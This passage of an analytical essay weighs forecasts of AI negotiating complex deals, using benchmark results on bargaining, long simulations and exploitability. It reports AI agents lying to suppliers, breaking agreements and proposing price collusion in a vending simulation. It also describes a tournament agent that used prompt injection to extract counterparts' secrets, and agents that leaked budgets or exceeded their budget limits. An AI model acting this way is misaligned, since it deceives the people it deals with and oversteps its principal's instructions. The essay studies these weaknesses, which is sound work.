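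Siddiqui and Delcker mostly recommend a limit rather than predict that governments will keep one. Delcker wants countries to draw red lines because he thinks machines might otherwise cross them. For these recommendations to support a forecast that AI may not conduct such negotiations, someone would have to pass the rule and enforce it against governments and firms that would gain by breaking it.

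Thirty years would be a plausible estimate if acceptance spread slowly from small contracts to large ones. Suppose companies now let software close contracts worth up to $50,000 without human approval, and this limit doubles every three years. To cover a $50m licence, the limit would have to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings and gives a date of late 2056. If it doubled every year, the date would be late 2036. I invented the starting limit and the doubling times, and I don't know of anyone who has measured the real ones.

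The limit probably depends on skill too, which weakens the claim that better AI won't bring the date closer. If an AI could secure $45m from the licence where a person would get $30m, the seller should send the AI even if that cut the chance of a deal from 60% to just over 40%. A company that refused on principle would lose money to competitors that didn't. Governments face much less of this pressure. A foreign ministry that keeps using ambassadors won't lose customers to a rival, and voters might punish a government that let an AI negotiate a border. The prediction that AI will never take over is therefore much more plausible for peace treaties than for drug licences.

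## Whether success in short exercises carries over to long negotiations

People who forecast 2031 and those who forecast the 2040s can both accept the PieArena results and still disagree about whether GPT-5's skill over six rounds would last through a year of talks.

Several groups published longer or linked tests in 2026, which make it possible to check whether the models that bargain well in short exercises also do well over a simulated month or year. For forecasting when AI will be able to conduct complex negotiations, it matters more whether a model that matches people over six rounds still matches them over a year. The main experiments below can't show that, because no people played the long versions.

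### What a short exercise leaves out

| What happens in long talks | In the drug licence | In a six-round exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New issues come up | In month five, the buyer asks who owns a diagnostic test that the seller developed alongside the drug | Both sides know every issue at the start |
| Facts change | A rival's drug fails, and the licence becomes more valuable | Payoffs stay the same |
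| People rely on old conversations | In month nine, the buyer says the seller once promised to pay for moving production | The whole conversation is a page or two long |
| Personnel change | The buyer's lead negotiator leaves, and the successor ignores an informal understanding | The counterpart never changes |
| Coalitions form | The seller's largest investor sides with the buyer because it wants a quick deal | Two parties negotiate alone |
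| The parties renegotiate | In year three, the buyer wants to postpone a trial | The exercise stops at agreement |

Diplomatic talks have the same features on a larger scale. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a panel at which Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, described negotiating the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics, a process that involved 193 countries and produced 55,000 comments. Charlie Posniak, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, listed three difficulties for software: relations between the parties change over time, some parties deliberately misrepresent their positions, and nobody has defined success for so many parties at once.

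AI might do better than people on some of the points in the table. A language model can read 55,000 comments, while a person who takes over a licence negotiation in month nine may never read most of the file. AI might do worse on other points, and the table alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

### How an early concession can damage a later stage

In the second month of the licence talks, the buyer offers the seller $1m to stop talking to other firms for nine months while the buyer's scientists check the trial data. No other term changes, so a negotiator who considers only this stage would take the money.

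But the seller's BATNA is another firm's $30m offer, and that firm won't wait nine months. Suppose the offer has lapsed by the time the parties settle the payment on approval, and the seller could now get only $10m elsewhere. With the $30m offer, the seller would have refused any payment below $50m, since a 60% chance of $50m is worth $30m. Now it would accept anything above about $17m. The buyer's limit is still $175m, because a 40% chance of paying that costs it $70m. If the parties settle halfway between their limits, the payment drops from $112.5m to about $96m, so the seller has given up $10m in expectation for $1m.

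A model could make this mistake and still look competent at both stages. It took a fee for a clause that did no harm that day, and months later it bargained well from a weak position. An exercise that gives each side a fixed BATNA can't detect the mistake, because it consisted of letting the BATNA get worse. A better negotiator would have offered 30 days of exclusivity or asked for a much larger fee. Human negotiators sign bad exclusivity clauses too, so an AI's mistakes mean little without a comparison with people.

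### Ten rounds of haggling

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what a high score in a short exercise can hide. It tested 13 models on the same 1,800 price negotiations, each lasting up to ten rounds. The opponent was a program with a hidden price limit, level of urgency and bargaining style, and a language model only put its decisions into words. Because the researchers knew how the program worked, they could calculate what an ideal strategy would have earned against it.

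A model's main score is the proportion of possible deals it closed multiplied by its average share of the pie in those deals. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of possible deals and took 52.3% of the pie in them, for a score of 0.52. Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer, 99.3%, but took 69.9%, for a score of 0.69. Counting only deals would have put Doubao first. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, which is small and much older, closed about 95% or more. The best model earned about 77% of what the ideal strategy would have.

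Some of the results are evidence against this skill carrying over to long negotiations. The models stated their beliefs about the opponent's limit, urgency and style in every round. For all the leading models, those beliefs got no more accurate over ten rounds, and some got worse. All 13 models also earned less when the opponent's wording gave real clues to its style. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, according to Zhang and colleagues.

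The researchers then gave the models extra information. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for each type of opponent closed only 1% of its gap to the ideal strategy, while telling it the opponent's actual type closed the gap entirely. The model failed to make good use of probabilities, which are all the licence negotiator will ever have about what the buyer's board would accept. However, a negotiator can learn far more about a company in a year of meetings than a model can learn about a program from ten messages. The beliefs that a model states may also differ from the ones behind its offers.

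The researchers also linked negotiations into a series. Seven models played a merchant who carried cash from one deal to the next, paid running costs, and went bankrupt if the money ran out. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had almost identical scores in single negotiations, 0.606 and 0.601. In the series, GPT-5.5 never went bankrupt and always ended with at least $380, while Grok averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one session out of four. GPT-4o-mini did worst in the series, with about $21, as expected from the single scores, but Grok's poor result could not have been predicted from them. One bankruptcy could be bad luck, so this is only a hint that small differences add up over a series. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier.

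*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is more encouraging. It covers bargaining over supply contracts when each side has private information, and it counts losses from delay as well as the value of the deal. In theory, two rational negotiators would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both. More capable models created more value and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. This supports the optimists' assumption that bargaining improves with general ability, though the paper again compares models with a theoretical negotiator rather than with people.

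### A board game with investments

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) had models play a version of Sidereal Confluence, a board game about trading. In each turn, players bargain in ordinary language and make binding trades, then convert their resources into more valuable ones, and finally submit sealed bids for assets that bring returns in later turns. A bad trade leaves a player short of materials for production and money for the auction, so each stage limits the next, as in the licence example.

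GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best when copies of one model played every seat, and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. The stronger models also stayed competitive in a 20-game tournament against other models. GPT-5 was a good negotiator in PieArena too, so this is mild evidence that the same models do well in short and long games. But GLM-4.7, which came out several months after GPT-5, did badly.

Feng and colleagues also read the game records to find out how the models lost value. One agent traded three units of industry, worth 3 in total on the game's price list, for a ship worth 1. Another held a scarce token that several players wanted and accepted the first offer without asking for others. Some agents made moves that each looked sensible but acquired too little productive capacity early on, so they finished weakly, which resembles the harm from signing the exclusivity clause in month two.

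These are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often such mistakes happened. The four pricing errors they describe came from GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen-Plus and Claude Opus 4. None came from GPT-5, which was already ten months old when the paper appeared. People can join the games through a website, but the published results include no human players, so they don't show whether a person would have sold the token for more.

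The researchers acknowledge that the game also leaves out conditional agreements, deferred payments and reputation. Players couldn't, for example, agree on a payment due when a milestone is reached. Winning every game would therefore show that a model can plan across linked stages, but not that it can judge whether a promise will be kept.

### A month in a simulated shop

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15 models $80,000 and an online wholesale business to run for 30 simulated days. The models chose products, bought stock, asked suppliers for better quotes, answered buyers, set prices, and applied for permits while tariffs, demand and competitors' prices changed. Each model had ten attempts.

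About half of all attempts (51%) lost money. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with an average of $188,488. A strategy the researchers wrote finished with $436,195, using only information the models could also see.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks that AI can't yet handle long commercial work, because a program, not a human trader, earned the $436,195. The people who wrote the program also built the simulator, and they could presumably refine the program between attempts, while the models had to start afresh each time. The result shows that much better play is possible, but not whether an experienced trader would beat Gemini.

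Newer models mostly did better than their predecessors. Kimi K2.6 averaged $52,533 and its successor, K3, averaged $112,278. GPT-5.5 made $117,481 and GPT-5.6 Sol made $168,867. Claude Opus 4.8 barely improved on Opus 4.6, at about $94,000 against $93,000, but Anthropic's Fable 5 reached $164,204. Models also showed signs that they can recover from their mistakes. By day 19 of one attempt, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its pricing program, sold the slow-moving goods cheaply, and wrote a new plan that kept the business going. These results fit the optimists' view that AI is progressing fast on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra came out after the study and may well do better still.

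The shop results are less informative about bargaining. Pan and colleagues compared sensible policies with careless ones to measure the value of each part of the business. Good pricing added about $50,000, while good answers to buyers added under $6,000. A policy that built relationships with suppliers finished with $104,904, slightly less than the $105,382 from a policy that ignored relationships. In a ten-year licence, by contrast, the relationship between the parties is a large part of the deal's value.

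Success in short conversations also didn't predict success over the month. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of buyers' inquiries into sales, the highest rate of any model, but came seventh in final wealth. Gemini 3.1 Pro converted only 57% and finished with the most. Across all 15 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.25 between conversion rate and final wealth, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With so few models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

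Five models took both this test and the haggling test:

| Model | Pie share in TERMS-Bench | Final wealth in Business Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | $93,066 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | $188,488 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.62 | $40,804 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | $117,481 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.60 | $52,533 |

The best haggler of the five models ended the month with less than half as much money as Gemini. The rank correlation is 0.3, which means very little with only five models and such close haggling scores. If anything, these figures are evidence against using a model's haggling score to predict its long-run commercial results. But bargaining was a small part of the shop's work, so the figures don't show that haggling skill itself disappears over a month.

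### A simulated year, and a real shop

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety company, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's score is the average of five attempts.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three recent models compete in a vending simulation and let them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other two, and lied to suppliers.

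A model that outperforms its rivals over a simulated year has some ability to pursue a goal over a long period, which supports the five-year view. But Opus 5 did so partly by breaking promises. A drug company that broke 11 agreements with a partner would probably be in court, and other firms would hear about it. A year-long test can therefore have the same flaw as a short exercise if the final score doesn't penalize a lost reputation.

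Results from earlier in the year were worse. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models run a supermarket for 180 simulated days, including choosing suppliers. Only a few lasted to the end, and even the best finished far behind a reference strategy, though the comparison was unfair because that strategy had privileged information about the simulation. The paper dates from March and doesn't cover the models that competed in the summer.

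Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude in charge of a real shop because, the company explains, a model's economic usefulness depends on working for days or weeks without help. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase was unprofitable because mistakes and discounts added up. The second phase went better, after the team introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the newer model contributed.

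### Several parties and several sessions

Very few tests require an agent to return to the same counterpart later. *SPAR* (November 2026), a paper about selling to businesses over several conversations, says that existing sales and negotiation agents all work within a "single interaction session" and cannot go back to a merchant with a better approach.

Negotiators have to remember earlier sessions, and *MemoryArena* (2026) tests this ability in AI agents with tasks that depend on one another. For example, an agent that bought a camera in one session must know which model it bought before it can choose a lens in another. It can no longer see the earlier session and must rely on its stored notes. But these tasks don't include another party who disputes what happened. A licence negotiator must remember what the seller said about production costs and also work out whether a buyer who gives a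 different account has misremembered it or is being deceptive.

Kong and Yang (2026) conclude in *TradeWar* that step-by-step reasoning and a memory of past conversations don't fully solve the problem of delayed results in negotiations. They had agents represent countries negotiating tariffs and trade shares in a simulation that carried out each agreement and calculated its effect on the countries' economies. Over 20 rounds, an agent that revised its strategy after seeing the results raised its economic score from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that couldn't carry lessons from one round to the next finished at 65.2.

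This slightly supports the optimists' view, since the agent improved without retraining of the underlying model. But unlike a licence negotiator, it had 20 attempts at similar talks and saw the consequences each time. The experiment ran only three times and the headline result doesn't include a human baseline, so the eight-point difference needs to be replicated.

Relationships between parties raise a similar problem. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same agents negotiate repeatedly over several issues. Trust from one game affects the next, and agents vote on every proposal. As the title suggests, agents can identify trustworthy partners and still have trouble reaching an agreement. If the seller's investor joined the licence talks, a negotiator would have to win the investor over as well as judge its motives.

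Models may also favour the strongest party in coalition talks. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates such talks between political parties, discusses an earlier benchmark built from 2,225 European Parliament records. On that benchmark, models without special instructions leaned towards the dominant parties' positions. A small seller facing a large drug company wouldn't want an agent with that bias, though it may be able to correct the bias by instructing its own agent. *Digital Pantheon* also criticises earlier coalition tests for scoring only the final agreement, which doesn't show which party pushed for which clause.

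*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) tries to make such games more realistic by basing them on actual talks. However, comparing results across these projects is risky. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) mentions an attempt to reproduce one well-known multi-party test, which found that scores can depend on the choice of model and on how researchers configure the software around it. A model's poor result in one long simulation may therefore partly reflect the set-up.

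### The Swiss trials

The Swiss foreign ministry commissioned one of the few studies based on real diplomatic files, and one of the oldest. The study used ChatGPT-4. Michael Ambühl, a former Swiss state secretary for foreign affairs, describes it in Comment Central's *AI shows promise as a tool for diplomacy*.

The model drafted a memorandum on nuclear cooperation that met diplomatic standards. It also drafted a cooperation charter for the Gulf region, which was more detailed than a human version but less creative. When the researchers asked for a new way to resolve disputes between Switzerland and the European Union, a real sticking point in their talks, the model only repeated ideas that people had already given it.

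For talks at the World Trade Organization, the team used conventional software to check whether a provisional deal could be improved for one party without making another worse off. The software worked, but only after people had assigned a numerical value to every outcome, so they still did much of the difficult work.

At the time, the Swiss–EU result was evidence against transfer, because the model could write a competent document but couldn't find a way out of a deadlock. It is weak evidence about AI in December 2026, because current models are several generations newer. The obvious next step would be to give one of them the same brief and have diplomats compare its proposals with human ones without knowing which are which.

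### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could settle most of this by having the same AI system and a group of professional licensing negotiators handle both a short and a long version of one deal. The short version would take an hour, with fixed payoffs and a complete list of issues. The long version would run from first contact through a signed contract and one renegotiation, lasting six months and taking each side about 40 working hours. Paid professionals would play the buyer in both versions. Everyone would communicate in writing, and the AI's replies would be delayed, so that the buyers couldn't easily tell whether they were facing an AI or a person.

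Before a long negotiation began, the organisers would list possible later events, such as the drug's approval or the buyer dropping it for a back-up compound, and give each a probability. To score the result, they would calculate what the contract pays in each case. A loophole or a careless exclusivity clause would lower the seller's score, just as a low price would.

The result that matters is how the gap between AI and people changes:

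change = (AI long − people long) − (AI short − people short)

Suppose the AI gets 55% of the pie in the short version, and the professionals get 50% in both versions. If the AI gets 54% in the long version, its lead over the professionals changes by −1 point, and nearly all of the skill has carried over. If it gets 45%, the change is −10 points, and its success in the short exercise was misleading.

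Individual results vary a lot. If their standard deviation is 20 points, each group would need to conduct about 70 long and 600 short negotiations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change. That would take roughly 10,200 hours of professional time and cost about $2m at $200 an hour. This is a lot for a university department but only 4% of the fixed price of one $50m licence.

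The organisers should also introduce each complication from the first table into a random half of the long negotiations. For example, the buyer's lead negotiator might leave in month four, or a rival drug might fail. The organisers could then see which complications hurt the AI more than people. If only personnel changes did, better record-keeping might fix the problem within a year or two. But a forecast date in the 2040s would be much easier to defend if the AI did worse whenever an issue came up that nobody had listed.

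## Whether an AI negotiator can withstand a counterpart who exploits it

A test score measures how well an agent does against the opponents it met in the test. A real counterpart can look for a weakness and exploit it every time. Suppose an AI earns the licence seller a surplus of $30m from most buyers but only $5m from a buyer who knows a particular trick. If one buyer in fifty knows it, the seller still averages $29.5m, and a tester would hardly notice. If every buyer learns it, the average drops to $5m, even though the model hasn't changed.

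A trick that works on one human negotiator may fail on the next, but copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses, so a buyer who finds one can use it against every company that relies on that model. For the same reason, the developer can fix the weakness for all of those companies at once. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether developers will fix weaknesses faster than counterparts find new ones.

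### The MIT negotiation competition

Tournaments are a good place to look for such tricks, because the entrants want to win. Researchers at MIT held one for AI negotiators in February 2025, and their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that entrants came from over 40 countries and that their agents conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. OpenAI supplied the models, and entrants wrote only the prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to behave.

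Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that entrants could practise on the sale of a used lamp before submitting an agent. The agents then negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin. The researchers scored how much value each pair created together, how much each agent claimed for itself, what impression it made on its counterpart, and how efficiently it negotiated.

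Agents with warm, sympathetic prompts generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, largely because their talks broke down less often. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal. But an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt said that only winning mattered, claimed little value because other agents kept walking away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value". It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it, and its counterparts were satisfied.

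Warmth may also work by exploiting a weakness in the opponent, since friendly messages led models to concede too much in TERMS-Bench. The prompt for Therapist 2.0 more or less told it to do this. The tournament can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A licence seller whose other offer has lapsed will probably put up with a rude buyer.

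The overall winner, "NegoMate", reasoned step by step before making offers, working out its role and objectives, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. Negotiation teachers recommend the same preparation, but few people would do it before every one of nearly 400 negotiations, as NegoMate did.

One of the agents that claimed the most value in the tournament used prompt injection, giving its counterparts text that they mistook for instructions, to obtain their private information. A benchmark like PieArena wouldn't reveal this weakness in its ordinary scenarios, because nobody in them tries the attack. The tournament shows that the weakness existed in early 2025 and was worth a lot to whoever exploited it. It doesn't show how common the weakness is today, because the models are now old and no people took part in the negotiations.

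### Agents that give too much away

A counterpart doesn't need to trick an agent that concedes without being tricked. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a December post for the software company Salesforce, reports that AI sellers did worse when told the buyer's priorities. In the underlying study, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so the findings are about systems older than the post.

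Each agent's result was scored from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. In their written reasoning, informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly. The sellers then gave buyers the model or interior the buyers wanted without asking for more money. The average final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on these features and deals where the buyer did.

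Salesforce also stresses that failed deals rose from 13% to 22% when the seller was informed, but this result is much less reliable than the buyer's gain. With 100 negotiations in each condition, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. In the paper's second experiment, only 5% of negotiations failed in what looks like the same uninformed condition.

Newer models have a similar problem. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by having each haggle with a copy of itself over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In some negotiations, one side had both price limits and the other had only its own limit and a range for the other side's. The informed side got less than half of the surplus with every model, whether it was buying or selling, although game theory predicts that it should get most.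 Informed sellers running on Opus 4.7 got 28%.

The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious demand and the informed side drifting towards it. Cosentino and colleagues likewise found that the first price anyone mentioned predicted the final price far better than how much either agent cared about price. First offers influence people too, and neither study included a human comparison. But a counterpart who notices that an agent drifts towards first offers can exploit this by asking for a lot. In the licence talks, the buyer's agent might learn from due diligence that the drug is worth less than it thought, yet still raise its offer because the seller started at $170m.

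### Bargaining for consumers

The best-documented list of errors is in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, including Jiaxin Pei and Alex Pentland of Stanford. They had nine models play both buyer and seller in negotiations of up to 30 rounds over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the list price.

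| Error | What the agent did | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking a limit | Bought above the budget, or sold below cost | Buyers 0.4% to 11.8%, sellers 0.3% to 7.9%, depending on the model |
| Overpaying | Paid more than the list price | Mostly with large budgets; GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models avoided it |
| Deadlock | Haggled for all 30 rounds without agreeing or walking away | Mostly weaker buyers with small budgets |
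| Settling early | Accepted a price because it was within budget | Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels |

The researchers then measured the cost of having the weaker agent, using 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. They started with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides. When they replaced the buyer with a weaker model, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more. When they replaced the seller, the sale price fell by 7% to 14%.

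The 14% that the paper calls a loss of profit is a fall in the sale price, so the loss of profit would be larger. If a seller's costs are 80% of the price, selling for 14% less removes 70% of the profit. The average price was about $1.4m, so houses must dominate these figures, which may not apply to phones. The weakest sellers, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, were already well behind the leading models at the time. A company could avoid much of this loss by using a better model, but only if it noticed the problem, which most people with the weaker agent in Project Deal did not.

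A counterpart can do more damage by getting an AI negotiator to believe something false, reveal a secret or exceed its instructions than by the familiar means of getting it to accept a bad price. A company needs a different defence against each of these three threats.

### Being deceived

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, GPT-5.2 scored the negotiations for honesty and credulity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The informed agents regularly misled the uninformed ones, who were slightly too trusting, but the informed agents still got the smaller share.

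That is only mildly reassuring, because in PieArena, models that lied more than their opponents tended to do a little better. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise their financial gains, the agents became stronger negotiators and less honest. A company that trains its own buying agent might therefore unintentionally produce a more effective liar than the ordinary models in these tests.

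Salesforce also tested persuasion more broadly. In 450 scenarios with six models that can process images, a seller agent tried to switch a buyer agent from its preferred product to another, such as from a BMW to a Tesla. Adding product photos or social-media-style posts made the sales pitch about 17% more effective than text alone. In tests with misinformation, models became more cautious when they read a description of a misleading image but easier to sway when they saw the image itself. This matters for licence negotiations, which involve many charts of trial results.

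In another 4,400 simulations, agents tried to spread an opinion through a social network. The agents' choices shifted, but they acknowledged a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages. A manager reading a negotiation transcript may therefore miss that the other side has changed the agent's view. Salesforce sells software for running AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need more safeguards around them, but the point about transcripts is still plausible.

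Nobody seems to have measured how often professional negotiators fall for the same claims. The closest comparison is *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), in which 216 people and several leading models played the same trading games. They achieved similar total gains with different strategies, which suggests that people and models get similar bargaining results under ordinary conditions but doesn't show which are easier to fool.

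Companies don't rely on a negotiator's ability to detect lies anyway. They use due diligence and clauses that make the seller pay if a statement turns out to be false, and both work equally well when the negotiator is a machine. But in the economic model in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), verification can rescue a deal only if it covers the point in dispute. Proof that the seller's agent followed its pricing rule may reassure a buyer who fears being overcharged, but it doesn't show whether the drug works.

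### Disclosing secrets

A negotiator can lose more money by leaking one number than by haggling poorly for months. While the licence seller still has its other offer, a payment of $112.5m on approval, halfway between the two sides' limits, gives it an expected surplus of $37.5m. If the buyer learns that the seller would accept $50m, it can offer $55m and refuse to move, which reduces the seller's expected surplus to $3m.

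The buyer agents in the Stanford study often revealed their budgets without any technical attack. They had instructions not to reveal the figure unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the list price, and some buyers agreed without objecting.

People also reveal figures by accident, and again there are no comparable rates. But people probably have an advantage against the prompt injection used in the MIT competition. Walsh's account suggests that a person would recognise the request as improper, while a model may comply because its developers trained it to follow instructions. A human negotiator who had promised to keep the seller's minimum secret would at least wonder why the buyer wanted to know it.

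A company can avoid the problem by not telling the agent the seller's minimum price. A separate program could store that number and report only whether a proposed final deal is acceptable, so no trick could make the agent reveal it. However, the agent would negotiate with less information, and a patient buyer could learn something from which deals the program rejected. This also works better for a price than for other secrets. The seller's negotiator needs to know about weak points in the trial data to answer questions about them, and needs to know that the company is short of cash to decide how long it can wait.

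### Departing from instructions

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent got a discount on the usual $1,000 and then agreed to pay $900. Pei said at the time that he wouldn't trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

All nine models stayed within the budget when it covered the list price. They broke limits when the budget was tight, especially when it was below the seller's cost and the only correct response was to walk away. In those negotiations, one small Qwen model sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time. A counterpart could exploit this weakness by refusing to concede until the agent breaks its own rules.

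More recent models seem better at sticking to a price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 never exceeded its price limit when facing a deliberately stubborn seller. But it closed only 6.6% of the deals, while a small model with special training closed 40%, so GPT-5.4 missed most of the valid deals available.

Human negotiators also exceed their instructions. A salesperson on commission may prefer a poor deal to no deal, and companies set discount limits for that reason. None of these studies gave people the same budgets and stubborn opponents, so it isn't clear whether a current model follows its instructions better or worse than a typical human buyer.

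This is the easiest failure to contain with controls outside the agent. If the payment software refuses any purchase over $500, the agent can't spend $900, even if it has promised to. Counterparts could learn the limit in advance from a signed mandate. But the worst mistakes in a drug licence don't break a numerical limit. A contract that pays $100m on approval but omits back-up compounds would pass an automatic price check, and a lawyer would still have to notice the omission.

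### An engineering problem or a lasting barrier

Optimists can point out that companies already use most of these defences to limit human negotiators' mistakes. Developers can also train models on known attacks. In the stubborn-seller test, special training helped a small model do much better than a leading one, so some of these weaknesses may come from a lack of practice.

Sceptics think the traits that make the models useful also make them exploitable. An agent has to read its counterpart's messages closely and respond to them, and they reach it as text, just like its principal's instructions. Training it to be helpful and agreeable improves it as an assistant but also makes it easier to bargain against. Telling it to bargain harder may not be enough. When Cosentino and colleagues required agents to name a concession and a demand in return before every offer, the deals became no more efficient.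 Defences may also stop working as attackers get better models.

A persistent attacker can also get past a defence that usually works. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, a counterpart who can make 100 independent attempts without penalty has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A long negotiation allows many attempts, which seems to support the sceptics.

But repeated attempts are risky when the other side knows who you are. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, each failure has a 10% chance of being noticed, and the seller walks out on noticing one, the probability of succeeding before discovery falls to about 9% (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1)). A drug company that got caught would also risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation with other sellers. Exploitation is therefore probably a bigger obstacle for agents that buy from thousands of strangers online than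 for one negotiating a licence with a well-known firm. The licence is worth more to an attacker, but its value also justifies paying people to watch for attacks.

### What should change from one model to the next

If these are engineering problems, newer models should become harder to exploit. The evidence so far depends on the weakness.

| Weakness | Evidence | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking a price limit | GPT-3.5 exceeded its budget 6.3% of the time, o3 2.7% and GPT-5.4, in a different test, 0% | Better |
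| Paying above the list price | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did it; GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini didn't | Better |
| Trusting the other side's claims (0 to 4) | GPT-5.2 scored 2.25 as a buyer and 2.35 as a seller; GPT-5.5 scored 2.31 and 2.51 | Flat or slightly worse |
| Believing misleading images | Stronger models were easier to sway, according to Venkit and colleagues | Worse |

Even among the encouraging results, newer models did not always do better. The small GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget only 0.4% of the time, less often than the newer o3. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that people adapted to the situation, while the models held to extreme positions regardless of their leverage. It concludes that negotiating ability "does not improve with better models". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Stanford results, where larger Qwen models got better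 deals as both buyers and sellers, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

Still, the models seem to be improving faster at obeying fixed rules than at judging whom to believe. Companies needed help with rules less, because they can enforce them with ordinary software.

A proper test would have to update the attacks along with the models. Developers can train a model to resist last year's attacks, and a falling success rate for those attacks would show only that the training had worked. Researchers should give attackers the newest models and a few weeks to find a weakness in each new negotiator. Suppose the attackers succeed 20% of the time in 2026. If that rate halves every year, it will be about 0.6% in 2031, and the optimists will have been right to call exploitation an engineering problem. If old attacks stop working but new ones still succeed 20% of the time, the sceptics'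 case will be much stronger.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's open-source simulation of a market run by agents, already lets researchers test how different models respond to fake credentials, psychological persuasion and prompt injection, and whether they favour offers because of the order in which they appear. To judge whether AI could replace professionals, researchers would also need to try the same deceptions on experienced human negotiators. Without that comparison, a model that falls for one lie in twenty might be judged unsafe for a $50m deal even if a licensing director would fall for two.

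## Why the forecasts are hard to check

Some forecasts about AI are easy to check, such as those about the board game Go, because a game has a winner and anyone can replay the moves. *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) asked Metaculus users in December 2015 about an AI victory at Go. They gave it a 90% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as "yes" less than three months later.

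A drug licence is much harder to judge. Suppose a company announces in 2031 that an AI system negotiated one of its licences from first contact to signature. People who forecast 2031 would say they were right. People who forecast the 2040s would object that the deal was simple or that staff had helped, and outsiders would have little way of telling who was right.

### What outsiders can't see

The forecasts are hard to check partly because their wording is vague. A forecast that AI will "be able to negotiate" could mean that it will do well in negotiation exercises, match professionals or have authority to sign agreements, and forecasters often don't specify which. Even those who do can disagree afterwards about whether a licence negotiation covering six issues counts as complex.

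Confidentiality makes the forecasts harder to check. The contract, messages and rejected offers normally stay private, so the public sees only a press release. Companies also choose which deals to announce. If ten firms each let an AI negotiate a licence and two of the deals go well, the public may hear only about those two.

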